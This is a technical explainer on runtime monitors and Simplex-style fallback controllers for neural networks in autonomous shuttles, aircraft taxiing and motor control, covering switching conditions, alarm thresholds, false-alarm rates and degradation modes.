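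Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* that the Simplex architecture was originally intended for testing new, complex controllers safely on critical systems. A neural network is like such a controller in that it may perform well without having been proved safe.

In the shuttle, the simple component might only brake in a straight line. It couldn't complete the route, but it only has to stop the shuttle. This works as long as the monitor switches to it early enough for the shuttle to stop in time.

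### The switching condition

The states from which the simple component can keep the system safe form the recoverable region, R. It is not enough for the system to be inside R at the moment of a check, because the network stays in control until the next check and could give the worst possible command. If the monitor checks every T seconds, it may leave the network in control only under this condition:

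every state reachable from the current state within T lies in R

At each check, the network can stay in control only if the next state will be in R whatever the network does. Otherwise the system has to switch immediately to the simple component, which takes over from a state in R and keeps the system there. A system that starts in R therefore never leaves it.

At 10 m/s, the shuttle needs 17.5 m to stop, so R contains the states in which the nearest obstacle is at least 17.5 m away. The monitor checks every 0.1 s, and the shuttle travels 1 m between checks, so the monitor must switch at least 1 m early, when the obstacle is closer than 18.5 m. If it did not switch at 18.4 m, for example, the next check would come at 17.4 m, which is 10 cm too late.

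The 1 m margin assumes constant speed. If a faulty network could accelerate the shuttle at 2 m/s², the speed at the next check would be 10.2 m/s and the stopping distance 18.1 m. The monitor would then have to switch at about 19.1 m.

Nesti and colleagues tested the architecture on a Furuta pendulum, a rod that swings freely at the end of a motor-driven horizontal arm. A small neural network moves the arm to keep the rod upright, and the simple component is a classical linear controller. Nobody can calculate this pendulum's recoverable region exactly, so the researchers approximated it with an ellipsoid that should fit inside the true region:

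xᵀPx < 1

Here x contains the two angles and their rates of change, and P is a matrix that makes the ellipsoid as large as possible. The value of xᵀPx is 0 when the rod is perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid, where the monitor switches to the linear controller.

The monitor returns control to the network only when the value is below 0.1. If it switched back as soon as the value fell below 1, the two controllers could alternate rapidly near that threshold, which can itself make a system unstable. When the researchers pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards a fall. The monitor switched to the linear controller, which steadied the rod before the network took over again.

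This monitor doesn't fully meet the switching condition, because it checks the current state without predicting the next one. Nesti and colleagues left out the prediction to save computing time. They argue that the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true region, which leaves a margin, and the omission caused no problems in their experiments. They still advise other designers to consider including the prediction. The control loop, including the network, took up to 3.98 ms of the 4 ms available. The monitor also checks whether the network's outputs arrive on time, because a late command is useless even if it is correct.

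In another test, a network steered a small rover along about 20 m of corridor using three distances from a lidar. The monitor used the same distances to define three zones. As an obstacle came closer, the simple component limited the speed first to 1.5 m/s and then to 1 m/s, and finally stopped the rover until an operator approved a restart. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the stop command came within 0.1 s.

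The researchers also simulated a cyberattack that doubled the network's speed commands. The network and the monitor ran on the same chip, but in isolated virtual machines, so the attack could not reach the monitor. The zones slowed the rover where necessary, and it completed the course.

However, the rover shows how easily a design can rely on an assumption about the network. The researchers made the side zones small because large ones would have caused many unnecessary stops in a corridor 2 m wide. They considered this safe partly because the network never commands more than 1 m/s. But the design treats the network as untrustworthy, and the simulated attack removed that limit. The rover completed the course at higher speed, but this does not prove that the side zones are large enough.

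### From control to perception

The pendulum's monitor gets its state from sensors that measure the angles directly. The shuttle's monitor needs the distance to the nearest obstacle and cannot rely on the primary network for it, so the simple component has to detect obstacles by itself.

This task is much easier than the network's, because braking requires only the knowledge that something solid is in the way, not whether it is a pedestrian or a bin. Bansal, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic Redundancy*, use Depth Clustering, a conventional algorithm that finds obstacles from the geometry of lidar data. In earlier work they had derived the conditions under which it always detects an obstacle. For the simulated lidar in their experiments, an obstacle of height y at distance x (both in metres) is certain to be detected if

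y ≥ 0.037x − 0.034

The algorithm often detects smaller or more distant obstacles too, but without a guarantee. An obstacle 0.75 m high, about the height of a car's rear end, meets the condition up to 21.2 m away. This distance limits how fast the vehicle may drive. With a maximum deceleration a, a delay L and a usable distance D, the highest safe speed is

v = −aL + √((aL)² + 2aD)

Bansal and colleagues assume a = 7.5 m/s², a delay of L = 0.01 s and a safety margin of 0.1 m, which gives a limit of 17.7 m/s, or 64 km/h. Their assumed delay is optimistic, because in their own measurements the obstacle detector took up to 38 ms and the fault handling up to 10 ms. With a delay of 48 ms, the limit falls slightly, to 17.4 m/s.

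If the shuttle had the same lidar, the switching distance of 18.5 m would require an obstacle to be at least 65 cm high. A standing adult or child is easily tall enough. A person lying in the road, perhaps 30 cm high, would meet the height requirement only within 9 m. To guarantee a stop for that person, the shuttle would have to drive at about 6.7 m/s instead of 10 m/s.

The guarantee also requires that the obstacle is wide enough for the beams to hit it, that it is not too close to the vehicle, and that each beam returns from the first object in its path. Fog violates the last requirement. Bansal and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, reducing the maximum speed to about a third in haze and a tenth in dense fog, where the limit here would be 1.8 m/s. If the fog is too dense even for that speed, the checker signals the main system to stop the vehicle in a safe place.

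The researchers tested the design in a simulator with Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. A car approached a stationary vehicle from distances of 10 to 100 m and at speeds of 5 to 40 m/s, with 800 runs for each configuration. In one configuration, they made the checker treat the obstacle as one that Apollo had missed. Below 17.7 m/s, the outcomes matched those of a car that braked fully from the start, which is the best response physically possible. Some collisions still happened because the car started too close to stop. For example, a car travelling at 15 m/s needs 15 m to brake, so it can't avoid a vehicle 10 m away.

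The checker is also fast. It took 7 ms on average to find obstacles, while one step of Apollo's perception took 69 ms.

The checker intervenes only when the network has missed an obstacle. If a deer jumps in front of the car and Apollo does not detect it, the checker brakes. Once Apollo detects the deer, the checker releases the brakes, even if the car then hits the deer. It does this because hitting the deer may be better than swerving into another car, and a checker that only detects obstacles cannot compare the two. The design therefore does not protect against a network that detects a pedestrian but plans a bad path.

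Unnecessary braking can be dangerous on a busy road, where it can be what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a safety-critical ghost. Bansal and colleagues understate this risk by treating such braking only as a loss of performance.

### Letting the checker use the network's output

Unnecessary braking is a serious weakness of Perception Simplex, a closely related design from the same group. Its lidar checker cannot identify lanes, so it treats a parked car beside the shuttle's lane much like one in it. The primary network usually has this information, but safety standards do not allow a verified component to rely on unverified outputs. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) shows when an exception to this rule is safe.

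They draw the driving software as a graph in which an arrow from one function to another means that errors can spread along it. The checker guards one function, here the network's obstacle detection. It may use another output only if no path of arrows connects that output with obstacle detection in either direction:

| Relation to obstacle detection | Example | May the checker use it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
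| Independent | Lane detection | Yes | An error in obstacle detection cannot reach the checker through it |
| Upstream | Preparation of the sensor data | No | One error could make both the network and the checker miss an object |
| Downstream | Planned path | No | The checker would depend on the output it checks, a loop that the proof does not cover |

If the shuttle's software wrongly filters out a person's lidar points as noise, for example, a checker that uses the filtered data will miss the person too. The checker must therefore use the unfiltered data.

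With lane information, the checker brakes for obstacles in the vehicle's own lane, only releases the throttle for those in adjacent lanes, and ignores the rest. The vehicle is still guaranteed not to collide if obstacle detection is the only function that fails.

The risk does increase when lane detection fails at the same time. Suppose a lane error alone causes an accident 20% of the time, an undetected obstacle causes one 90% of the time without a checker, and half of all lane errors mislead a checker that uses lanes. If both functions fail, the probability of an accident is 20% with a checker that ignores lanes, 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 56% with one that uses them, and 92% without a checker.

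Bansal and colleagues reply that a vehicle needs correct lane detection anyway, just as it needs working brakes, and that the original guarantee never covered a double failure. That is formally true, but their condition concerns how errors spread and does not rule out a single cause of both failures. In their experiments, a single end-to-end model, TransFuser++, produced both outputs from the same camera and lidar data. Glare could therefore make it miss a pedestrian and misplace the lane in the same image. Gottschalk and colleagues found that networks with a shared sensor make strongly correlated errors, which suggests that such double failures may not be rare.

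The experiments took place in the simulator CARLA, with ten runs for each combination. The researchers replayed driving commands from an empty road, so the network's behaviour was that of a system that had missed the obstacle:

| System | Collisions with an obstacle in the lane | Routes completed with an obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
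| Synergistic Simplex with lane information | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

A shuttle that gets past a parked car in only one run out of ten would be impractical, so the lane information matters a great deal. Even with it, Synergistic Simplex took 15.1 s in the runs it completed, compared with 10.5 s for the network alone.

Information also flows from the checker to the planner. When the network proposes an unsafe action, the checker sends the obstacle's position to the planner and requests a new plan instead of braking at once. If the new plan passes verification, the vehicle follows it. Otherwise, the checker brakes. This preserves the guarantee because every action is either verified or the checker's own. In another simulator, nuPlan, the vehicle completed 29 of 39 runs this way. TransFuser++ cannot accept such corrections, so the researchers did not test both directions in one system.

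The proof rests on the strong assumptions that all sensors work and that all obstacles stand still or move away from the vehicle. These assumptions suit a motorway with separated carriageways better than a town centre. The shuttle takes 3 s to stop from 10 m/s, and a cyclist approaching at 5 m/s covers 15 m in that time, so the checker would have to react at 32.5 m instead of 17.5 m, plus the margin for the time between checks. The simulated lidar delivered data only twice a second, and the shuttle would travel 5 m between readings.

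### Aircraft taxiing and electric motors

Aircraft engineers use the same arrangement and call it runtime assurance. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by He, Schumann and Yu, applies it to an aircraft that follows the centre line of a runway on the ground. A network uses images from a wing-mounted camera to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading, and a simple controller then steers. If a monitor detects a violation, a switch replaces the network with a fallback, such as estimating the position from speed and direction, or stopping and contacting a remote operator.

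The monitor checks the network's output and the aircraft's behaviour against time-based rules that tolerate short disturbances. It does not locate the centre line independently. One rule raises an alarm if a heading error above 10° persists for more than 10 s. At the speed limit of 5 m/s, an aircraft pointing 10° off course drifts 8.7 m sideways in that time. Whether the alarm comes early enough depends on the runway's width and the aircraft's starting position.

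To choose such limits, the researchers ran the system many times in a flight simulator. When they allowed a deviation of 40 feet (12 m), the system performed well only between about 9 am and 1 pm. The network was trained on bright images, so it performed poorly on darker morning ones. In the afternoon, the aircraft's own shadow caused errors.

They also placed a black square on the camera image to represent dirt or an insect. The square was harmless in many places, but it could make the network fail near the horizon and close to the front wheel. The monitor therefore uses a conventional algorithm to locate dirt and compares its position with a map of these sensitive areas, which avoids shutting down the network for a harmless spot. Because the sensitive areas depend on the network's training, engineers would have to repeat the analysis whenever they retrain it. He and colleagues present the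 design and the analysis behind it, but do not measure how reliably the monitor switches.

The right fallback is less obvious when a network replaces a sensor. *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems* (Scholz, Schäfer et al., 2025), from the chipmaker Infineon and the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, describes a controller for electric motors in vehicles. The controller needs the angle of the rotor, the turning part of the motor, to point the magnetic field in the right direction. At higher speeds, a network estimates this angle from currents and voltages, which saves the cost and space of a physical sensor.

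In simulations, the motor's speed stayed within 2% of its target for some errors of 5° to 10°, but Scholz and colleagues set a tolerance of 3° to leave a margin. When they disturbed the network's inputs with noise, brief dropouts and wrongly scaled signals, at least 95% of its estimates stayed within the tolerance. A constant offset in the measurements could push more of them outside it.

The researchers tried to detect such inputs with four statistical methods that compare them with the training data. For the largest offset, the best method flagged about 65% of the inputs and the worst flagged 5%. No method worked for every disturbance, so the researchers recommend additional system-level checks, with a backup controller or rule-based logic to take over when the network fails.

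Basic physics can be more useful here than a general novelty detector. The three currents in a typical three-phase motor add up to zero, so a controller that measures all three can detect an offset in one current sensor by adding the readings. This check does not replace the missing angle, so the motor still needs a fallback.

### End-to-end driving networks with a safety stack

Car manufacturers are adopting similar designs because of end-to-end networks, which turn sensor data directly into a path or steering commands. These networks may not produce a list of objects for a plausibility check to examine, so a separate system with its own perception is especially useful.

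NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software, which the Mercedes-Benz CLA uses, runs an end-to-end network in parallel with a conventional safety stack, according to Kani in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*. The safety stack is a complete chain of software for sensing, planning and acting, and NVIDIA calls its perception and planning safety-certified. The end-to-end side runs Alpamayo, a model that reasons about a scene before choosing an action. Constellation Research reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also lists a "policy and safety evaluator" as part of the full system.

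This evaluator seems to correspond to the monitor in the Simplex architecture. Whether the combination offers a comparable guarantee depends on its switching rule and on what engineers have proved about the conventional stack, and NVIDIA's product description covers neither. A safety certificate usually shows that developers followed a rigorous process, not that they proved the software detects every obstacle above a certain height.

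The CLA was the best performer of 2025 in Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme. That rating covers the whole car, including crash protection as well as driver assistance, so it does not show how much the second stack contributes. The CLA's system still relies on a driver to supervise it.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also describes a checker, a separate layer in the car that verifies each path from the main driving model. Waymo (2026) calls this layer essential for driverless operation, because it is hard to understand how a purely end-to-end system reaches its decisions. But the layer is itself AI-based, so it is not a simple, verified component in Sha's sense.

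A learned checker can probably tell a parked car in the next lane from an obstacle ahead, and so avoid much of the braking that made Perception Simplex impractical. But engineers cannot derive a formula for which obstacles it will always detect. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that even the best AI models still hallucinate (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). That is a good reason to have a separate checker, but a learned checker can hallucinate too. Its value depends on how often it accepts a dangerous path that the main model proposes, which engineers have to measure because they cannot prove it.

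## Setting alarm thresholds and measuring what a monitor adds

An object either breaks a plausibility rule or doesn't. Many runtime monitors instead calculate a score for how suspicious an image or output is, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. That threshold determines how many errors the monitor catches and how often it stops the shuttle unnecessarily.

### Watching inputs, activations and outputs

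*Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) sorts monitors by whether they examine the network's input, its activations (the numbers its inner layers calculate) or its output. All the monitors in the survey run beside the network without changing it, so engineers can add one without retraining the network.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built an input monitor for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft:

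1. Calculate four properties of every training image: brightness, colour saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy, which is low for a uniform grey image and high for one with many different tones.
2. For each property, find the range that contains all but the most extreme values, for example 99% of them.
3. During the flight, calculate the same properties for each new image and raise an alarm if any of them is outside its range.

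This monitor can catch glare, heavy blur and sensor noise before the network processes the image. It can't catch an error on an image that looks ordinary overall. For example, in the shuttle's images, a pedestrian in a dark coat in front of a dark wall would hardly change the overall brightness.

The same researchers also built an activation monitor. They ran the training images through the network and recorded the numbers in the last layer before the output for every correct detection. They then divided these records into groups and noted the smallest and largest value of each number in each group. These ranges form a "box" of normal values for the group. Suppose there are only two numbers, and in one group they range from 2 to 5 and from 0.5 to 1.5. The monitor accepts a new detection with the values 3 and 1 because both are within range. It rejects one with the values 3 and 2.4 unless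 another group's box contains it.

Wrong detections are left out of the records because they are often outliers that stretch the boxes. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) excluded them from a similar monitor for image classifiers in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, and the monitor then caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, with almost no increase in false alarms.

A box monitor can catch an error on an ordinary-looking image if the image produces unusual activations in the network, but it accepts errors whose activations resemble those of correct detections. Like most plausibility checks, this version also can't detect objects that the network misses. Schotschneider and colleagues describe another activation monitor, by Yatbaz and colleagues, that looks for missed objects in lidar data. It worked better with activations from the network's early layers than with those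 from the last layer.

The simplest output monitor uses the network's own confidence. A classifier calculates a raw score z for each class, and the softmax function turns these scores into values that add up to 1:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (sum of e^(zⱼ) over all classes j)

If the raw scores are 2 for "pedestrian", 1 for "cyclist" and 0 for "background", softmax converts them to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The monitor raises an alarm if the largest value, here 0.67, is below a threshold such as 0.8. This catches cases where the top two classes score almost equally. But if the network gives a pedestrian on an advertising poster a raw "pedestrian" score of 6 and the other scores stay the same, the largest value is 0.99 and the monitor accepts the error. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the outputs differ. It needs several times as much computation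 and still misses errors that are the same in every run.

Schotschneider and colleagues conclude that no single monitor covers all risks. In their mapping of the literature, activation monitors cover the widest range of problems but often need a lot of computing. How much they need depends on the method; a box monitor only compares numbers with limits. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a more specific activation check, which discards a prediction, however confident, if the features that the network relies on to locate the runway are absent.

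### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Much of the research on monitors is about novelty detection, or out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising inputs unlike the training data. Engineers would rather know whether the output is wrong. These problems overlap, but a network can handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on a familiar one.

Guérin and colleagues measured how much this matters by simulating a perfect novelty detector. They used 27 combinations of familiar and unfamiliar images and two network architectures. Some of the unfamiliar images showed classes the network had never learned. Others were brightened, blurred or pixelated, or contained changes designed to mislead the network. Because they knew which images were unfamiliar, they could reject exactly those and count the remaining errors.

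Even with unknown classes, where every unfamiliar image produces an error, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most tests. It did worse on the altered images, where it also rejected many correct outputs. One network classified 94% of the original images correctly, and 80% after a moderate increase in brightness. A detector that rejected all the brightened images would discard four correct outputs for every wrong one.

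A novelty detector misses the errors a network makes on familiar images, so the share of errors it catches depends on how common unfamiliar images are. Suppose a network misclassifies 7% of familiar images and all unfamiliar ones. In a test with 10,000 of each, it makes 10,700 errors, and a perfect novelty detector catches 10,000 of them, or 93%. On a regular shuttle route, perhaps 1% of images are unfamiliar. Out of 10,000 images, the network then misclassifies 100 unfamiliar and 693 familiar ones, and the same detector catches only 13% of the errors.

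Novelty tests can also lead to choosing the wrong monitor. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors and found that ranking them by errors caught gave a different order from ranking them by novelties recognised. Unfamiliar images still belong in the test set. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* recommends including every threat the safety analysis identifies, because a monitor may catch errors well under one threat and badly under another.

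### Three measures of a monitor

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that describe what a monitor adds to a system and what it costs. Let S be a score for how safely the system behaves after an output and M a score for how well it carries out its task. Averaged over all test cases,

safety gain = S with monitor − S without monitor
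residual hazard = S with a perfect network − S with monitor
availability cost = M without monitor − M with monitor

In the simplest version, every wrong output that the monitor accepts is equally dangerous and every correct output that it rejects is equally costly. With n test images, the measures become

safety gain = wrong outputs rejected / n
residual hazard = wrong outputs accepted / n
availability cost = correct outputs rejected / n

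The first two add up to the network's own error rate, which no monitor can change.

Suppose the shuttle's engineers test a monitor on 1,000 images, and the network gets 50 of them wrong. With a strict threshold, the monitor rejects 40 of the wrong outputs and 95 of the 950 correct ones. With a lenient threshold, it rejects 30 wrong outputs and 19 correct ones.

| Measure | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
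|---|---|---|
| Safety gain | 40/1,000 = 0.040 | 30/1,000 = 0.030 |
| Residual hazard | 10/1,000 = 0.010 | 20/1,000 = 0.020 |
| Availability cost | 95/1,000 = 0.095 | 19/1,000 = 0.019 |

The strict threshold halves the residual hazard but reduces availability by five times as much. The better choice depends on what the shuttle does when the monitor raises an alarm.

Dario and colleagues used these measures on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. Besides the input and activation monitors, they tested one that compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the approach path in the operational design domain. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the images, partly because the researchers required its box to match the runway unusually closely. The table's random rejection column gives the safety gain from discarding the same number of images at random.

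| Monitor | Share of images rejected | Safety gain | Gain from random rejection | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| Position and attitude | 0.205 | 0.046 | 0.041 | 0.156 | 0.159 |
| Input | 0.191 | 0.041 | 0.039 | 0.161 | 0.150 |
| Activation | 0.106 | 0.040 | 0.021 | 0.162 | 0.066 |
| All three | 0.408 | 0.097 | 0.082 | 0.105 | 0.311 |

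Together, the three monitors remove about half of the hazard, but they reject 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would remove about 41% of the hazard. Only the activation monitor does clearly better than random rejection. The network is still wrong on 18% of the images the monitors accept. Dario and colleagues consider the availability too low for a safety-critical system.

The input monitor is more useful when conditions change. When the researchers blurred the images heavily, the network was wrong on 62% of them, and the input monitor rejected every image. The activation monitor caught only about a fifth of those errors.

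### Choosing the threshold

The usual procedure is a search over labelled examples. Engineers calculate the monitor's score for each one, sort the scores, and try a threshold at every position in the list. They keep the one that does best on a chosen measure. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, compared two common measures:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
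g-mean = √(recall × specificity)

Recall is the share of errors that the monitor rejects, precision is the share of its rejections that are errors, and specificity is the share of correct outputs that it accepts. In the shuttle example, the strict threshold has a higher g-mean than the lenient one (0.85 against 0.77) but a lower F1 (0.43 against 0.61).

The disagreement arises because precision depends on how common errors are in the test set. If 90% of the examples are errors, a monitor that rejects everything has an F1 of 0.95. In 116 of 864 experiments on image classifiers, Dang and colleagues found that optimising F1 produced a threshold that rejected every image in the evaluation. They corrected this by balancing the numbers of errors and correct outputs. Thresholds optimised for F1 then missed fewer errors than those optimised for g-mean, but rejected more correct outputs.

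The best threshold also depends on the examples used for tuning. Tuning worked best on ordinary images plus examples of the exact threat the monitor would later face. But a monitor is mainly meant for unforeseen threats, and engineers who had examples of a threat would normally train the network on them. Adding a mixture of other threats did not make up for lacking examples of the exact one. When the threat is unknown, Dang and colleagues recommend tuning on ordinary images with g-mean. They doubt that published results, which often assume a known threat, carry over to real use.

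Researchers often report results at a threshold that accepts 95% of correct outputs. At the shuttle's ten images a second, the other 5% amount to about 1,800 false alarms an hour.

### Rare errors and repeated alarms

Even a much better monitor produces mostly false alarms if dangerous errors are rare. Suppose 0.1% of the shuttle's frames (single camera images) contain a dangerous error, and the monitor catches 95% of these errors with a false alarm rate of 2%. Out of 100,000 frames, 100 contain an error and 99,900 do not:

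real alarms = 0.95 × 100 = 95
false alarms = 0.02 × 99,900 = 1,998
share of alarms that are real = 95/(95 + 1,998) ≈ 4.5%

At ten frames a second, a 2% false alarm rate produces about 720 false alarms an hour, or one every five seconds. Catching the last 5% of errors would hardly change the share of alarms that are real. To make half of them real, engineers would have to reduce the false alarm rate to below 0.1%.

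As with detections, engineers can require several alarms in a row, for example three, before the shuttle reacts. If false alarms were independent from frame to frame, the probability of three in a row would be 0.02³ = 0.000008, and the shuttle would brake unnecessarily about once every three and a half hours.

Waiting for the third alarm delays the reaction by at least 0.2 s, during which the shuttle travels 2 m. With a delay of 0.2 s, it stops half a metre short of a person who was 20 m ahead. This requires an alarm in each of the first three frames, which has a probability of 0.95³ ≈ 86% if the frames are independent. If any of these frames doesn't trigger an alarm, the delay is at least 0.3 s and the shuttle can't stop in time.

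Real frames are not independent, because two images taken a tenth of a second apart show almost the same scene. A shadow or a patch of fog that triggers a false alarm in one frame will probably do so in the next. Suppose the monitor still has a false alarm rate of 2%, but each false alarm has a 90% chance of being followed by another. The probability of three in a row is then 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 1.6%, so waiting for three alarms lowers the false alarm rate by only about a fifth and still adds the 2 m of travel.

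Dario and colleagues' tests show that false alarms can depend strongly on conditions. Their input monitor rejected 19% of the original images and 95% of those with the densest simulated fog. The network was right on 71% of these foggy images, so most of the rejections in fog were false alarms. An aircraft in such fog would get one long alarm that no rule about consecutive frames could filter out.

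The same dependence affects missed errors. A 95% detection rate could mean that the monitor misses one frame in twenty of every dangerous error, which is harmless, or that it misses one error in twenty entirely. Engineers should therefore count whole events, as they do for joint failures of two channels, and report false alarms per hour of driving. They should also avoid using recordings of the same place in both the tuning and the test data. Dario and colleagues split their training and validation images by runway for this reason.

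### From frames to braking

Guerin and colleagues tested how well per-frame scores predict the behaviour of a whole vehicle. In the driving simulator CARLA, a pedestrian steps out between parked cars, and a car with a camera-based neural network has to brake. The monitor raises an alarm if the image has too little contrast or if a bounding box suddenly appears in front of the car. Any alarm stops the car for the rest of the run. The researchers ran the scene 53 times with different disturbances, such as smoke, sun flare and lost pixels.

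| How the researchers scored the monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in single frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Collisions and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor removes three quarters of the hazard with little downside when judged on single frames. In the complete system, it prevents only half of the collisions and reduces driving time by 80 percentage points. A run lasts 220 frames, and one false alarm ends it because the simulated car stops instantly and never restarts. If 6.5% of frames trigger a false alarm independently, the first one comes after about 15 frames on average. The car's stopping behaviour exaggerates the loss of driving time, but a monitor that performs well on single frames can still be useless in a vehicle.

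False alarms can reduce safety too. Guerin and colleagues also tested a monitor for drones making an emergency landing in a city. The monitor checks the landing sites that the network proposes, and if it rejects all of them, the drone opens a parachute wherever it is. The monitor's safety gain was 0.805 when measured on individual sites, but only 0.108 when measured on where the drone finally came down, because rejecting a good site can leave no other safe one.

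### What unnecessary braking costs on the road

The best-documented case of unnecessary braking involves Tesla cars. In February 2022 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation after 354 complaints that cars had braked for no visible reason (NHTSA, *Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2022). By the end, the investigation covered 695,000 cars and about 25,900 reports, most of them made to Tesla. NHTSA closed it on 29 June 2026 (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026).

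NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) gives a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers" as one reason for closing the investigation. The cars typically slowed by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. NHTSA found no collisions or injuries. Tesla changed the software in early 2022, and reports to NHTSA later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026.

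This is good evidence that brief, partial braking rarely causes a crash when a driver is supervising. But drivers usually overrode the system by pressing the accelerator, which nobody in a driverless shuttle can do. The falling numbers are weaker evidence, since NHTSA notes that complaints rose and fell with publicity. The agency also states that closing the case is not a finding that no safety defect exists. Some of Tesla's data also matched the removal of radar in mid-2021, which counts against the idea that removing radar fixes false alarms.

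Hard braking by robotaxis has injured test drivers. At the end of August 2026, TechCrunch published a review of workplace injury data from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). According to *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026), TechCrunch counted at least 24 injuries to test drivers of Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, in 2024 and 2025. Most followed hard braking or sharp manoeuvres without a collision. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* mentions a driver in Phoenix who could not work for more than 150 days after the car braked for an unexplained reason. Zoox drivers described sudden stops for debris that was not there.

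Some of these injuries had causes other than false alarms. Richman reports that in one case the car stopped hard for real children. In others, a Zoox car stopped because its driving system had shut down after an internal problem. The true number of injuries may be higher, because OSHA requires only some to be reported, as Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* points out. Both companies say the injuries are few compared with the millions of miles they drive in tests.

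People outside the car can also be hurt. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *谷歌亚马逊自动驾驶翻车！安全员变身试验品* (2026) that NHTSA investigated Zoox in May 2024 after motorcyclists were injured running into the back of two of its test cars that had braked suddenly. Zoox recalled 258 vehicles the following year to correct their braking.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* finds that when Waymo's cars contributed to crashes, they were almost always being too cautious, as when one stopped on a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge. It also cites Waymo's estimate that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities. Excessive caution has evidently not cancelled out the safety benefit, although crash statistics can omit injuries that happen without a collision, such as a passenger's whiplash.

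The evidence supports setting a separate threshold for each reaction. In the base-rate example, the monitor raises 21 false alarms for every real one. Braking hard at each alarm therefore reduces total harm only if ignoring a real alarm is more than 21 times as harmful as an unnecessary emergency stop, which is far from certain when a motorcyclist is close behind. Easing off the accelerator does so little harm that these alarms can justify it, even though each has only a 4.5% chance of being real.

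## Designing the steps of degradation

Engineers plan several levels of reduced operation in advance and decide which failure leads to which level. A doubtful alarm justifies easing off the accelerator, whereas a failed lidar may force a shuttle to stop. A vehicle that can only drive normally or brake hard has no suitable response to most problems of intermediate severity.

### Fail-safe, fail-degraded and fail-operational

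Engineers use these three terms to describe how a system behaves after a fault, but they disagree on what the terms mean. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, found that some publications call a system fail-operational only if it keeps working fully, while others use the term for a system that works just long enough to reach a stop.

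Their own definitions depend on whether the system is in a safe state (one without unreasonable risk), whether it still provides its function, and how well it does so. Nominal performance is the performance engineers expect when the system has no fault.

| Term | Safe state | Function | Example in the shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | Yes | Continues with at least nominal performance | One of two power supplies fails and the other carries the full load |
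| Fail-degraded | Yes | Continues below nominal performance | One lidar fails and the shuttle drives on more slowly |
| Fail-safe | Yes | Ends in a defined way | The shuttle parks in a lay-by and stays there |
| Fail-unsafe | No | May or may not continue | The shuttle drives on without being able to detect people |

Each term applies to a particular combination of faults. The shuttle can be fail-operational when one power supply fails and fail-unsafe when both do. Ten possible faults give 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 combinations, and the whole shuttle is fail-operational only if the design can handle all of them. Engineers often assume that only one fault occurs at a time, which leaves ten cases to analyse, but this assumption fails when a blown fuse switches off two sensors.

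The response to a fault can also be classified differently at each level of the system. Stolte and colleagues give the example of electronic steering with two motors. If motor A detects an internal fault and stops producing torque, the motor is fail-safe. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if motor B can supply all the torque the vehicle needs, and fail-degraded if B supplies less but still enough to steer safely. If B supplies too little, motor A's orderly shutdown leaves the vehicle unable to steer. Ariane 5 failed in a similar way when its inertial reference units shut down as specified.

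These definitions cover only faults, and Stolte and colleagues leave functional insufficiencies to future work. Fog can take away the same ability as a broken sensor even though it is not a fault, so the shuttle can respond to both with the same reduced mode. The loss is harder to notice with an insufficiency, because a network that misses people keeps sending plausible lists, whereas a dead lidar stops sending data.

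### Why a minimal risk condition may not be safe

A draft of ISO 21448 treats a vehicle's minimal risk condition as a safe state, while the technical report ISO/TR 4804 distinguishes between the two. Stolte and colleagues support the distinction. The minimal risk condition is the state the vehicle's safety mechanisms bring it to, and the remaining risk can still be higher than society accepts. For example, stopping just past a blind bend on an unlit road may be a shuttle's best available option and still leave it in serious danger.

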